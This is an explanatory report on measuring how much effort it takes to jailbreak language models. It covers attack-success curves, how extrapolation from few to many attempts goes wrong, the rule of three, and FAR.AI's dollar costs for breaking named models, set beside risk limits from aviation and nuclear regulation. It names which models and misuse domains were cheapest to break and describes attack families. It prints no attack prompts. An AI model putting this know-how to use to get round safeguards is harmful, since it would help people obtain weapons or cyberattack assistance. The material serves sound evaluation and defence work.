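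Safety training lowered the rewriting attack's success rate against Qwen3-4B from 98% to 75% but raised the gradient-based attack's from 36% to 67%, so no single curve describes this model's resistance. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training covered attacks written in ordinary language, while the gradient-based attack produces strings unlike anything in it. An attacker who could choose among the three attacks would have used the template attack both before and after the training, and the effort needed to reach 50% success that way rose by only about 16%.

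Further training can reduce the compute an attack needs. The researchers tested four successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The template attack needed 9.2 TFLOPs to reach a 50% success rate on the untuned model and 52.4 after the first stage of tuning. The compute needed then fell to 40.9 and 25.7 TFLOPs after the two later stages, as the success rate within ten queries rose from 50% to 67% and then 90%. A curve measured partway through training can therefore overstate the released version's resistance.

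Averages over all requests can also hide types of harm that a model is weak against. For the Qwen3 model with extra safety training, the compute needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold between types of harm, and was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime. A developer mainly worried about one kind of misuse therefore needs a separate curve for it.

Some curves level off. When the researchers prepared a gradient-based attack on a small model and used it on a larger one, its success rate rose quickly at first but reached only 15% within ten steps. They attribute this ceiling to the quality of the attack and the resistance of the larger model, so more computation of the same kind would probably not have helped. However, ten queries is very few, and the study included no attacks designed around a particular model's defences. The results show how much the choice of attack matters,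 but they can't be used to estimate how much effort a persistent attacker would need to break a leading commercial model.

### What counts as a success

The height of the curve depends on how replies are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests to an older open model 100 times without any jailbreak. A test that only looks for refusal phrases counted at least one success for every request, a rate of 100%. An AI judge that also considered how specific and convincing the replies were put the rate at 50%. Some of the replies were incoherent or had nothing to do with the request.

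More attempts make a judge's mistakes more damaging. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, the chance of at least one false success is 1% after one attempt but 63% after 100. A curve can therefore climb steeply even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Testers can reduce this problem by having people check the replies that the judge marked as successes. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reports such a check for two judges. Reviewers agreed that 14% of the replies flagged by one judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the other.

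Even a correct judge may count answers that would barely help an attacker. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the attack succeeded on 67 of 100 requests within 100 attempts. When they counted only replies with specific, usable detail, the number fell to 24. The lower figure is more relevant to a release decision, though it doesn't show whether the attacker could carry out the instructions.

### From few attempts to many

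Evaluators may have to use a test with 100 attempts per request to estimate the success rate of attackers who make thousands. Putting the average success rate per attempt, p, into the formula for N independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives a wrong estimate when some requests are harder to get answered than others.

Suppose half the requests yield 20% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate per attempt is 10%, so the formula predicts 65% after ten attempts and nearly 100% after 100. The true rate after ten attempts is

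½ × (1 − 0.8^10) = 45%,

and it levels off at 50%, because more attempts achieve nothing against the requests that never yield. Unequal difficulty always pushes the curve below the formula's prediction. The easy requests give way early, and the remaining ones are harder than average.

Measured results can differ from the formula by much more. Zhang and colleagues compared two defences on a small open model. One stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the other 95.6%, so the formula predicts that about 18% and 99% of requests will succeed within 100 attempts. The measured figures were 12% and 10%, so the defence that was weaker on single attempts did slightly better over 100. That defence used a separate classifier that gave nearly the same result each time it was run on the same prompt, so a few requests got through repeatedly and most never did.

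Another common method is to fit a power law to the early part of the curve, which assumes that each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of requests still unbroken by the same factor. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can mislead. The early points all come from the same data, so they are not independent evidence, and a power law may hold only after many attempts.

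For example, suppose the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It falls from 100% after one attempt to 17% after ten. A power law through those two points predicts that 0.08% will remain after 10,000 attempts, but 4% actually remain, about fifty times as many. The first term produces most of the early drop and then becomes negligible. After that, the curve depends on a small group of hard requests that had little effect on the early results. Kazdan and colleagues therefore recommend spending more of the testing budget on the requests that have been broken least often, since these determine the curve after many attempts.

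### The Beta model and Budget@τ

Feng and colleagues model the unequal difficulty directly. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance θ of yielding on any attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). A request with chance θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging over the distribution gives the share of requests that remain unbroken:

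∫₀¹ (1 − θ)^N × θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1) / B(α, β) dθ = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β).

Here B(a, b) is the beta function, the integral of t^(a−1) (1 − t)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. The calculation is simple because the extra factor (1 − θ)^N only raises an exponent from β − 1 to β + N − 1. The success rate is therefore

ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β).

When the number of attempts N is large, the share of requests still unbroken is roughly proportional to N^(−α). A small α means that many requests have a close-to-zero chance of being broken on any one attempt, so the success curve rises slowly. With α = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts cuts the unbroken share by about half.

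The curves for two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini cross because the share left unbroken fell at a different rate for each attack. The attack that did better on the first attempt had a fitted α of 0.16, so each tenfold increase in attempts reduced its unbroken share by 31%. The other attack had an α of 0.37, so the same increase reduced its unbroken share by 57%. The fitted curves cross at about nine attempts, and the measured ranking had reversed by 15 attempts.

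Feng and colleagues tested the statistical model on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which used each request's observed success rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. It underestimated the risk because it assigned no chance of success to any request for which all 100 attempts had failed. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations.

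The model can also be turned around to estimate the effort needed for a given success rate. Budget@τ is the predicted number of attempts at which the attack succeeds on a share τ of requests. If testers have measured the success rate at n attempts, it is approximately

Budget@τ ≈ n × [(1 − ASR(n)) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α).

This form is often more useful for a release decision, because a developer can compare the number of attempts with how many an attacker might be willing to make. In three tests with τ = 95%, the method predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The predictions were good, but none extrapolated far beyond the data, because the testers had already made 200 attempts per request.

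Predictions further ahead are very sensitive to α. Suppose an attack has broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.3. Budget@90% is then 100 × 4^(1/0.3), or about 10,000 attempts. It would be about 26,000 if α were really 0.25, and about 5,000 if α were 0.35. A small error in the fit can therefore make the model look several times as hard to break as it is.

The basic model also implies that every request succeeds with enough attempts. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which a share π of requests never succeeds, so the curve levels off at 1 − π. Testers can't determine π with certainty from a limited number of attempts, because they can't distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in a million attempts.

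### Disputes over extrapolation

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that a model of this kind failed even on the data they had fitted it to. Using a version that assumes some requests can never be broken, they calculated a success rate of 55.3% at 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 67.0%. In two other cases, they calculated 18.9% against a measured 22.0%, and 9.3% against a measured 15.0%. Attacks succeeded on nearly every attempt for some requests and only rarely for many others, and a single Beta distribution fitted this pattern poorly. They drew no conclusions about budgets above 100 attempts.

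This objection to the original method is weaker than it may seem. Zhang and colleagues used a different fitting procedure, and the version that Feng and colleagues prefer starts from the measured success rate, so it always matches the data at that point. But its slope could still be wrong, and the same mixture of easy and hard requests could still make its predictions inaccurate at higher budgets.

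Biroli tested extrapolation over a longer range in September, using up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests. A power law has a fixed exponent, but the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. The unbroken share shrank increasingly fast, so a power law fitted to the early attempts would have made the model look safer than it was. The error goes the other way in the example of a small group of very hard requests, so testers can't correct for it by adding a margin in one direction.

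Biroli proposes a five-parameter model in which requests' chances of success follow a roughly log-normal distribution, with fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution has. When fitted to 100 attempts and extended to 10,000, it typically misestimated the share of requests still unbroken by a factor of about 1.2 on two language models. The Beta model was off by a factor of 1.7 on one and almost 2 on the other. Fixed power laws generally did worse, with errors from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 20 depending on the language model and the judge.

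The last part of a measured curve may reflect the test set more than the model. Biroli disputes a finding by Halder and colleagues, published in March, that the power law eventually gives way to a much faster, exponential decline in the unbroken share. With a limited set of requests, only the hardest one is likely to remain unbroken after enough effort. The curve then describes that single request, whose chance of surviving declines exponentially. A larger test set would contain harder requests, so the change would come later.

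All these methods assume that each request's chance of succeeding stays the same across attempts. Kazdan and colleagues and Biroli both explicitly exclude attacks that adapt to earlier replies. The published tests support extrapolating simple repeated attacks tenfold reasonably well, and a hundredfold on small open models. They provide no basis for extrapolating to an attacker who learns from each failure, because that attacker's chance of success may rise with every attempt.

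### When no attack succeeds

The best-protected models may survive every attempt in a test. The measured success rate is then zero, but the true rate may not be. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a complete failure, testers set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

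(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 attempts with no successes, testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate per attempt is below about 3%, and after 1,000, below about 0.3%. Some studies report a slightly higher limit because they use a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. Zhang and colleagues, for example, give 3.6% for 0 successes in 100.

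This limit is much less reassuring when the attacker can also make many attempts. At a success rate of 0.3% per attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So even if 1,000 test attempts all fail, the next attacker to make 1,000 attempts could still have a 95% chance of success. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is at most 1%, testers would need about 300,000 independent failures with no successes.

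Repeated attempts on the same request are not fully independent. Suppose testers try 100 requests ten times each and every attempt fails. They have made 1,000 attempts but sampled only 100 requests, so up to about 3% of all such requests could still work every time. Testers should use 100 for n when estimating success on new requests, and 1,000 when estimating success on further attempts at the requests they have already tried.

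The rule also applies only to the kind of attack the testers sampled. The *AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak for two models among 1,000 random combinations of known techniques. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations are universal jailbreaks, and a random search would need to try at least 333 on average to find one. But the toolkit allows more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could still work if the sample was representative, and an expert may know which ones to try. For models like these, the leaderboard therefore publishes a minimum cost for a random search, with a note that the true cost could be far higher.

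The leaderboard also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so its result puts no upper limit on how often those would succeed. However many attacks of one kind fail, another kind may still work. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues of 12 defences that had reportedly stopped nearly every attack in their original tests. When the researchers designed attacks for each defence, more than 90% of those attacks succeeded.

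## How much effort do current models' safeguards demand?

Public tests of leading models report the effort needed to bypass safeguards in dollars, hours of expert work, or success rate per attempt. The most detailed dollar figures here come from FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit that attacked four companies' flagship models with the same jailbreaks in June and July 2026. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber misuse.

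### FAR.AI's test

The main results are for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The 1,000 random and 500 expert-built attacks combined techniques from a set of 67, most adapted from public papers, code and forums. One experienced red-teamer specified all the expert-built attacks.

FAR.AI wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of the five domains. Half ask for technical information that has little or no legitimate use, and half are less technical but openly harmful. Trying every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the testers filtered the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

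| Stage | Requests in the domain | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

An attack that passed the third stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The first stage rejects few effective attacks. An attack that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight, compared with 6% for an attack that works on 20% of requests.

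### How FAR.AI calculates a dollar cost

FAR.AI assumes an attacker who works through the random attacks one by one and stops at the first universal jailbreak. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Candidates that survive get a longer test of 103 attempts in total, which includes the first eight. The expected cost is roughly

price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate.

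The number 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. The attacker wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak that works on only 75% of requests, and an 80% chance of recognising one that works on 85%. The corresponding values of the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.84, so the attacker needs

[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 103 attempts.

For example, suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in ten passes a quick first check of eight attempts and gets 95 more, and one in a hundred is universal. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate and tries 100 candidates, which costs $87.50. Without the first check, each candidate would take 103 attempts and the total would be $515. In FAR.AI's results, skipping this check made a jailbreak about 5 to 11 times as expensive to find.

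The formula also raises the cost when the successful attacks resemble each other. FAR.AI measures the overlap between two attacks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number of different techniques in the pair, leaving out any technique that every attack uses. If n equally successful attacks all overlap by ρ, the cost is multiplied by

1 + (n − 1)ρ.

The estimated effort to find ten attacks that overlap by half would therefore be 5.5 times that for ten unrelated ones. FAR.AI reasons that ten versions of one idea expose only one weakness, not the ten that separate ideas would. This correction is debatable, because an attacker who draws at random from FAR.AI's own pool will find one of ten working attacks equally fast whether or not the ten are similar. The correction makes more sense for attackers with other toolkits, who may lack the one idea that works.

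### What the test found

The counts in this table include only attacks that were universal in at least one domain. The dollar figures are the estimated costs of finding one universal jailbreak in the given domain by random search.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal, of 500 expert-built attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
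| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

About 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in some domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Someone with this expert's judgement would need about one or two attempts on average to find a universal attack, while a random search would need about 16 against Grok and 56 against Gemini. With so few attempts needed, the expert's labour would probably be the main expense.

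FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok or Gemini. It also sent all its requests without any jailbreak and recorded how many the companies' systems blocked before the model could answer. The systems around Gemini and Grok blocked more than 80% of the biological requests and none of the cyber ones. Anthropic's blocked every request in all five domains. OpenAI's blocked fewer than 20% of the chemical, nuclear and explosives requests before the model could answer, but no universal jailbreak worked in those domains either, so GPT-5.6 Sol's other safeguards must have stopped the jailbreaks.

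A newer model isn't always harder to break. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The expert found no universal jailbreaks in any domain on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models.

### Why the headline costs are lower

FAR.AI's headline costs per universal jailbreak are $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, lower than any of the domain estimates for the same models. Each is the amount FAR.AI spent on random attacks against the model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI therefore spent about $3,650 on Grok (63 jailbreaks × $58) and $5,000 on Gemini (18 jailbreaks × $278).

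An average divides the total cost among many jailbreaks, but an attacker may need only one and has to pay for the whole search that leads to it. The average also counts near-duplicates as separate jailbreaks and includes any attack that reached 75% in the third stage. The domain estimates are stricter about borderline attacks. Under the published formula, an attack that measured exactly 75% has just over a one-in-three chance of passing the longer test.

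The choice of measure changes which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber misuse as Grok 4.5's cheapest domain, at an average of $24, but in the table above cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four broken domains, at $206. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were similar or only just reached the cut-off. The domain average can be lower than the overall $58 because an attack that works in several domains counts in each of them but only once in the overall total.

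According to the same announcement, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. This doesn't match the technical results, which include no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. Most of the jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one domain.

### How far to trust the figures

FAR.AI's red-teamers read 600 replies and found that the automated grader had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for its measured success rate to reach 75%. The test therefore probably undercounted universal jailbreaks and overestimated the effort needed to find one.

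This matters most for biology, where the grader missed a third of the real jailbreaks. If the misses had been spread evenly, even a perfect attack would have scored only 67% and failed. They can't have been spread that evenly, since the testers found biological jailbreaks in Grok 4.3, but the lack of any in the newer models is still weaker evidence than it looks. The grader probably missed fewer jailbreaks in the strongest models, since reviewers found none in 100 random replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

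The $14,200 minimum comes from the rule of three, so it mostly reflects the size of the test. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many random attacks without success, the minimum would have been about ten times higher, even with the same safeguards.

The $14,200 figure may be too high even as a minimum. It is the same for all four models and for attackers who skip the quick first check, so FAR.AI seems to have assumed that every candidate gets the full 103 attempts. Against a well-protected model, an attacker would drop almost every candidate after eight attempts, and the search would cost about 8/103 as much, or $1,100. The proven gap between Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 would then shrink from 69–139 times, depending on the domain, to 5–11 times. The actual gap could still be far larger, because nobody knows what a successful search would cost.

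All the dollar estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, including its grader. The formula also omits account bans, although confirming one jailbreak takes 103 harmful requests, any of which could alert the developer.

FAR.AI used fixed attacks and left out adaptive ones, which it says cost substantially more, because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. Its head, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the result is therefore a minimum standard, not the hardest possible test. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

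### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI turned its test into a proposed requirement, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires developers to have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found jailbreak built from the listed techniques reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI considers the standard achievable because several developers already use the necessary defences.

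The *AI Security Leaderboard* says that failing its test shows a model's safeguards are below the state of the art, but that passing doesn't make the model secure. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the whole test, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. The standard can identify models that take little effort to break, but it can't establish whether a model that passes is safe enough to release. That depends on how dangerous the model's abilities are and on attacks that the standard doesn't include.

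### Hours of expert work

AISI's measurements of 10 minutes and more than 7 hours come from stress tests in which an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so the 40-fold difference in time reflects how hard they were to find. AISI also checked whether its jailbreaks made the models less useful to an attacker, and found that the jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

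The effort a jailbreak takes can depend as much on the kind of misuse as on the model. AISI found that one model took far longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, put the times at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for the other requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies also estimated that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and modify, are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. An attacker who has the files can easily remove a model's refusal training and switch off any separate classifiers.

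AISI published these results in December 2025. They cover models released up to October 2025, so they include none of the four models in FAR.AI's main comparison.

AISI attributes the improvement to additional layers of safeguards and faster repair of known jailbreaks. One of these layers was Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. FAR.AI thinks the strongest safeguards in its test resulted from more than a year of work on such layers.

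The title of Anthropic's 2025 paper on the classifiers refers to "thousands of hours of red teaming". This figure can't be compared directly with AISI's 7 hours, the time it took to find one working jailbreak. A red-teaming programme's total includes the hours of everyone who took part, including people who found nothing or repeated each other's work. If 300 people each spend 10 hours on a model, the total is 3,000 hours, but they may never have tried an attack that takes one person 20 hours to develop.

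### Success rates by number of attempts

An attacker without a jailbreak can still ask a model the same question repeatedly. FAR.AI sent each of its 360 requests ten times in plain form and counted a success if any of the ten replies gave real help. Grok 4.5 answered 15 requests (4%), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Even Grok's rate is far below the 75% at which a jailbreak counts as universal.

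OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. In Gray Swan's tests of chemical misuse, which include jailbreaks, a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of breaking Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Neon. Gray Swan reports higher rates for biological misuse on both models, whereas FAR.AI found biology the hardest domain to break on Grok and Gemini. The two organisations used different requests and attacks, so the difference doesn't show that biological safeguards have become weaker.

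Gray Swan also runs public competitions, in which people with a financial incentive can adapt their attacks as they go. In a November 2026 challenge with 24 models, attacks succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and on 11.4% against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. On average, participants needed about 333 messages for each successful attack on GPT-6.1 Terra and about nine for each one on Nemotron.

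Getting a single harmful answer can take very little effort, even from a model that resists universal jailbreaks. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Next Web, researchers at Cisco got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The number of turns does not measure how much that information would help someone build a weapon.

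Published figures may also leave out some of the attacks that take the least effort. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that confidentiality agreements with developers prevent researchers from publishing some of the jailbreaks they find. Some researchers may not report their findings because looking for harmful answers can violate a developer's terms of use.

### Why hours and dollars don't convert

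Putting a price on expert time doesn't produce a meaningful ranking of these results. At an assumed $200 an hour, AISI's two jailbreaks cost about $33 and $1,400 in labour. The second figure would rank above FAR.AI's estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and below its minimum for Claude Fable 5.

FAR.AI measures the dollar cost of sending messages in a random search through known techniques, while AISI measures the hours an expert spends working out an attack. Breaking the harder of AISI's two models required a new jailbreak. If no combination of known techniques works on a model, the random search will fail no matter how much is spent, although an expert might break the same model in 7 hours. Conversely, a random search could spend $200 to find an unlikely combination that an expert would have taken days to think of.

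The two measures also respond to different changes. If a developer halves the price of using its model, FAR.AI's estimate halves too, but an expert would need just as long to get past the same safeguards. If someone publishes a jailbreak that took months to invent, the next expert may need only minutes, but FAR.AI's estimate stays the same until its testers add the technique to their pool.

A beginner lacks both FAR.AI's toolkit and the AISI experts' years of practice, and no fixed rate for converting labour into computation can account for both differences. To compare the measures properly, testers would have to run both kinds of attack on the same version of a model, with the same requests and the same definition of success, and record labour and computation separately.

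Developers are also looking for a common way to describe jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system modelled on the severity scores that security teams give software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by the abilities it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy. Such a grade would help a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first. But ease of deployment describes the effort of using a known jailbreak rather than the effort of finding one, which AISI measured in hours and FAR.AI in dollars.

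## How do safety-critical industries set acceptable risk, and what do they do about attackers?

Even after measuring how hard a model is to break, developers still have to decide how hard it should be. Regulators of factories, aircraft and nuclear plants have faced a similar problem for decades. They limit how often accidents may cause a given amount of harm, but for deliberate attacks they mostly specify which attackers a system must withstand.

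### Three bands of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work in Britain, including those from chemical plants. HSE's 2001 report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sorts risks into three bands. An unacceptable risk rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. A broadly acceptable risk is so small that the regulator usually requires no further reduction. A tolerable risk falls between the two, and people accept it for its benefits, provided whoever creates it keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

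For one person's risk of death, the boundaries are roughly:

| Boundary | Annual risk of death |
|---|---|
| Broadly acceptable to tolerable, for anyone | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Tolerable to unacceptable, for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable to unacceptable, for workers | 1 in 1,000 |

HSE treats these figures as guidelines and admits that the upper limits rarely decide a case. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, which is far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. The ALARP duty matters more in practice because it applies even when a risk is well within the limit.

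Under this duty, a company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, explained the calculation for major chemical sites. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentioned a suggestion that companies whose risks are close to the unacceptable band should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit.

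For example, suppose a new valve would cut the annual chance of an accident that kills ten people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, and would last 20 years. On average it would prevent

10 × 0.00005 × 20 = 0.01 deaths,

which is worth £16,500. With a factor of ten, the company would have to install the valve if it cost up to £165,000.

The regulator also expects companies to follow established good practice whatever the calculated risk, so a company can't skip standard precautions by producing a low estimate. This matters because, as Koessler and colleagues warn, a numerical limit gives companies an incentive to make their risk estimates artificially low.

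HSE describes three basic ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable. A regulator can set a maximum risk for every individual, compare the costs of safety measures with their benefits, or require state-of-the-art precautions. Each has weaknesses when used alone, so the three bands combine them. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for AI safeguards relies on the third method, requiring state-of-the-art precautions.

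HSE first published this three-band framework in 1988, and says that its principles haven't changed and that it still relies on them.

### Limits for aircraft and reactors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets stricter limits on equipment failures that would do more harm. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits for airliners as average probabilities per flight hour:

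| Effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

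The figure of one in a billion comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours, and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This left one accident per 10 million hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and divided the allowance equally among them:

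10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The limit therefore applies to each type of failure and not to the aircraft as a whole.

The FAA doesn't accept a calculated probability on its own. With narrow exceptions, it doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely. Even a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

Nuclear regulators set targets for how often a reactor's core is damaged, a serious accident that may or may not release radiation. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set a target of at most one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of operation for existing reactors, and one per 100,000 years for new ones. If 400 reactors exactly met the first target, one would suffer severe core damage every 25 years on average.

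The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also looks at how much risk a proposed change to a plant would add. It treats an increase in core-damage frequency of less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year as very small, and doesn't normally consider changes that would add more than 1 in 100,000 per year. A limit on a model's uplift would similarly apply to added risk rather than total risk.

AI developers have set few limits this precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared 12 companies' safety policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many policies used words like "severe" without any measurable condition. This may be partly because older industries could learn gradually from accidents, while AI developers have little comparable experience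 and worry about some harms that could be irreversible.

### A limit drawn as a line

A chemical site might have a small accident every few decades and a disaster once in 100,000 years. To limit both, safety engineers use a frequency-severity curve, also called an FN-curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F(N), the expected number of accidents per year that kill N or more people.

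Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed treating the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people are likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. This figure came from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where government ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

To limit accidents of other sizes, HSE drew a line through this point. The line has a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, which means that accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. Because 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, the limit is

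F(N) = 0.01 / N per year.

Take an imaginary site where four accidents are possible. The table gives all frequencies per million years, so the limit is 10,000/N.

| Deaths | Frequency of this accident | Frequency of this many deaths or more | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| 100 | 90 | 110 | 100 |
| 20 | 200 | 310 | 500 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,310 | 2,000 |

The site's curve adds up the frequencies of the possible accidents one at a time, starting with the worst. An accident that kills 400 people also counts as one that kills at least 100, so the frequency of 100 or more deaths is 20 + 90 = 110. This exceeds the limit of 100, so the site fails, although each accident would pass if it were the only one possible. The operator could meet the limit by halving the frequency of the worst accident, which would reduce the total to 10 + 90 = 100.

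The site's expected number of deaths is 0.026 per year, or about one every 38 years, but this average doesn't show which size of accident breaks the limit.

The slope of the line is a policy choice. The Netherlands has used a steeper line, under which accidents with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. HSE noted that research had questioned whether large accidents should get this extra weight. It also cautioned that its own limit is meant for major industrial sites and may not suit other dangers, such as burst dams or stadium crushes.

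Regulators can apply a limit to a whole FN-curve, and a similar limit could apply to an AI model's effort curve. But an FN-curve also requires estimating how often each event will happen, which is much harder for attacks than for accidents.

### Why accident probabilities don't fit attackers

The one-in-a-billion limit doesn't apply to deliberate attacks. The FAA tells manufacturers to account for external events such as lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of these events excludes sabotage.

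One reason to treat attackers separately is that accident calculations often assume failures are independent. Suppose an aircraft has two separate control systems, and each fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But someone who knows how to disable one system may be able to disable the other at the same time, and then the second adds almost no protection.

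Attackers also look for the weakest point. If nine of a building's ten doors each stopped 99.9% of break-ins and the tenth stopped only 90%, an intruder who chose a door at random would get in 1.1% of the time. An intruder who knew which door was weak would get in 10% of the time, and strengthening the other nine doors would not lower that rate.

Past frequencies are also a poor guide to future attacks. Engineers can use past records to estimate future lightning strikes because the strike rate doesn't depend on how well an aircraft is protected. But attackers may give up or switch targets when a defence improves. They also learn from each other and may copy a successful attack, whereas other operators usually respond to an accident by trying to prevent a repeat.

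In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council made a similar criticism of a government assessment of bioterrorism risk. The assessment had treated terrorists' decisions as random events with fixed probabilities, although terrorists can change their plans in response to a country's defenses.

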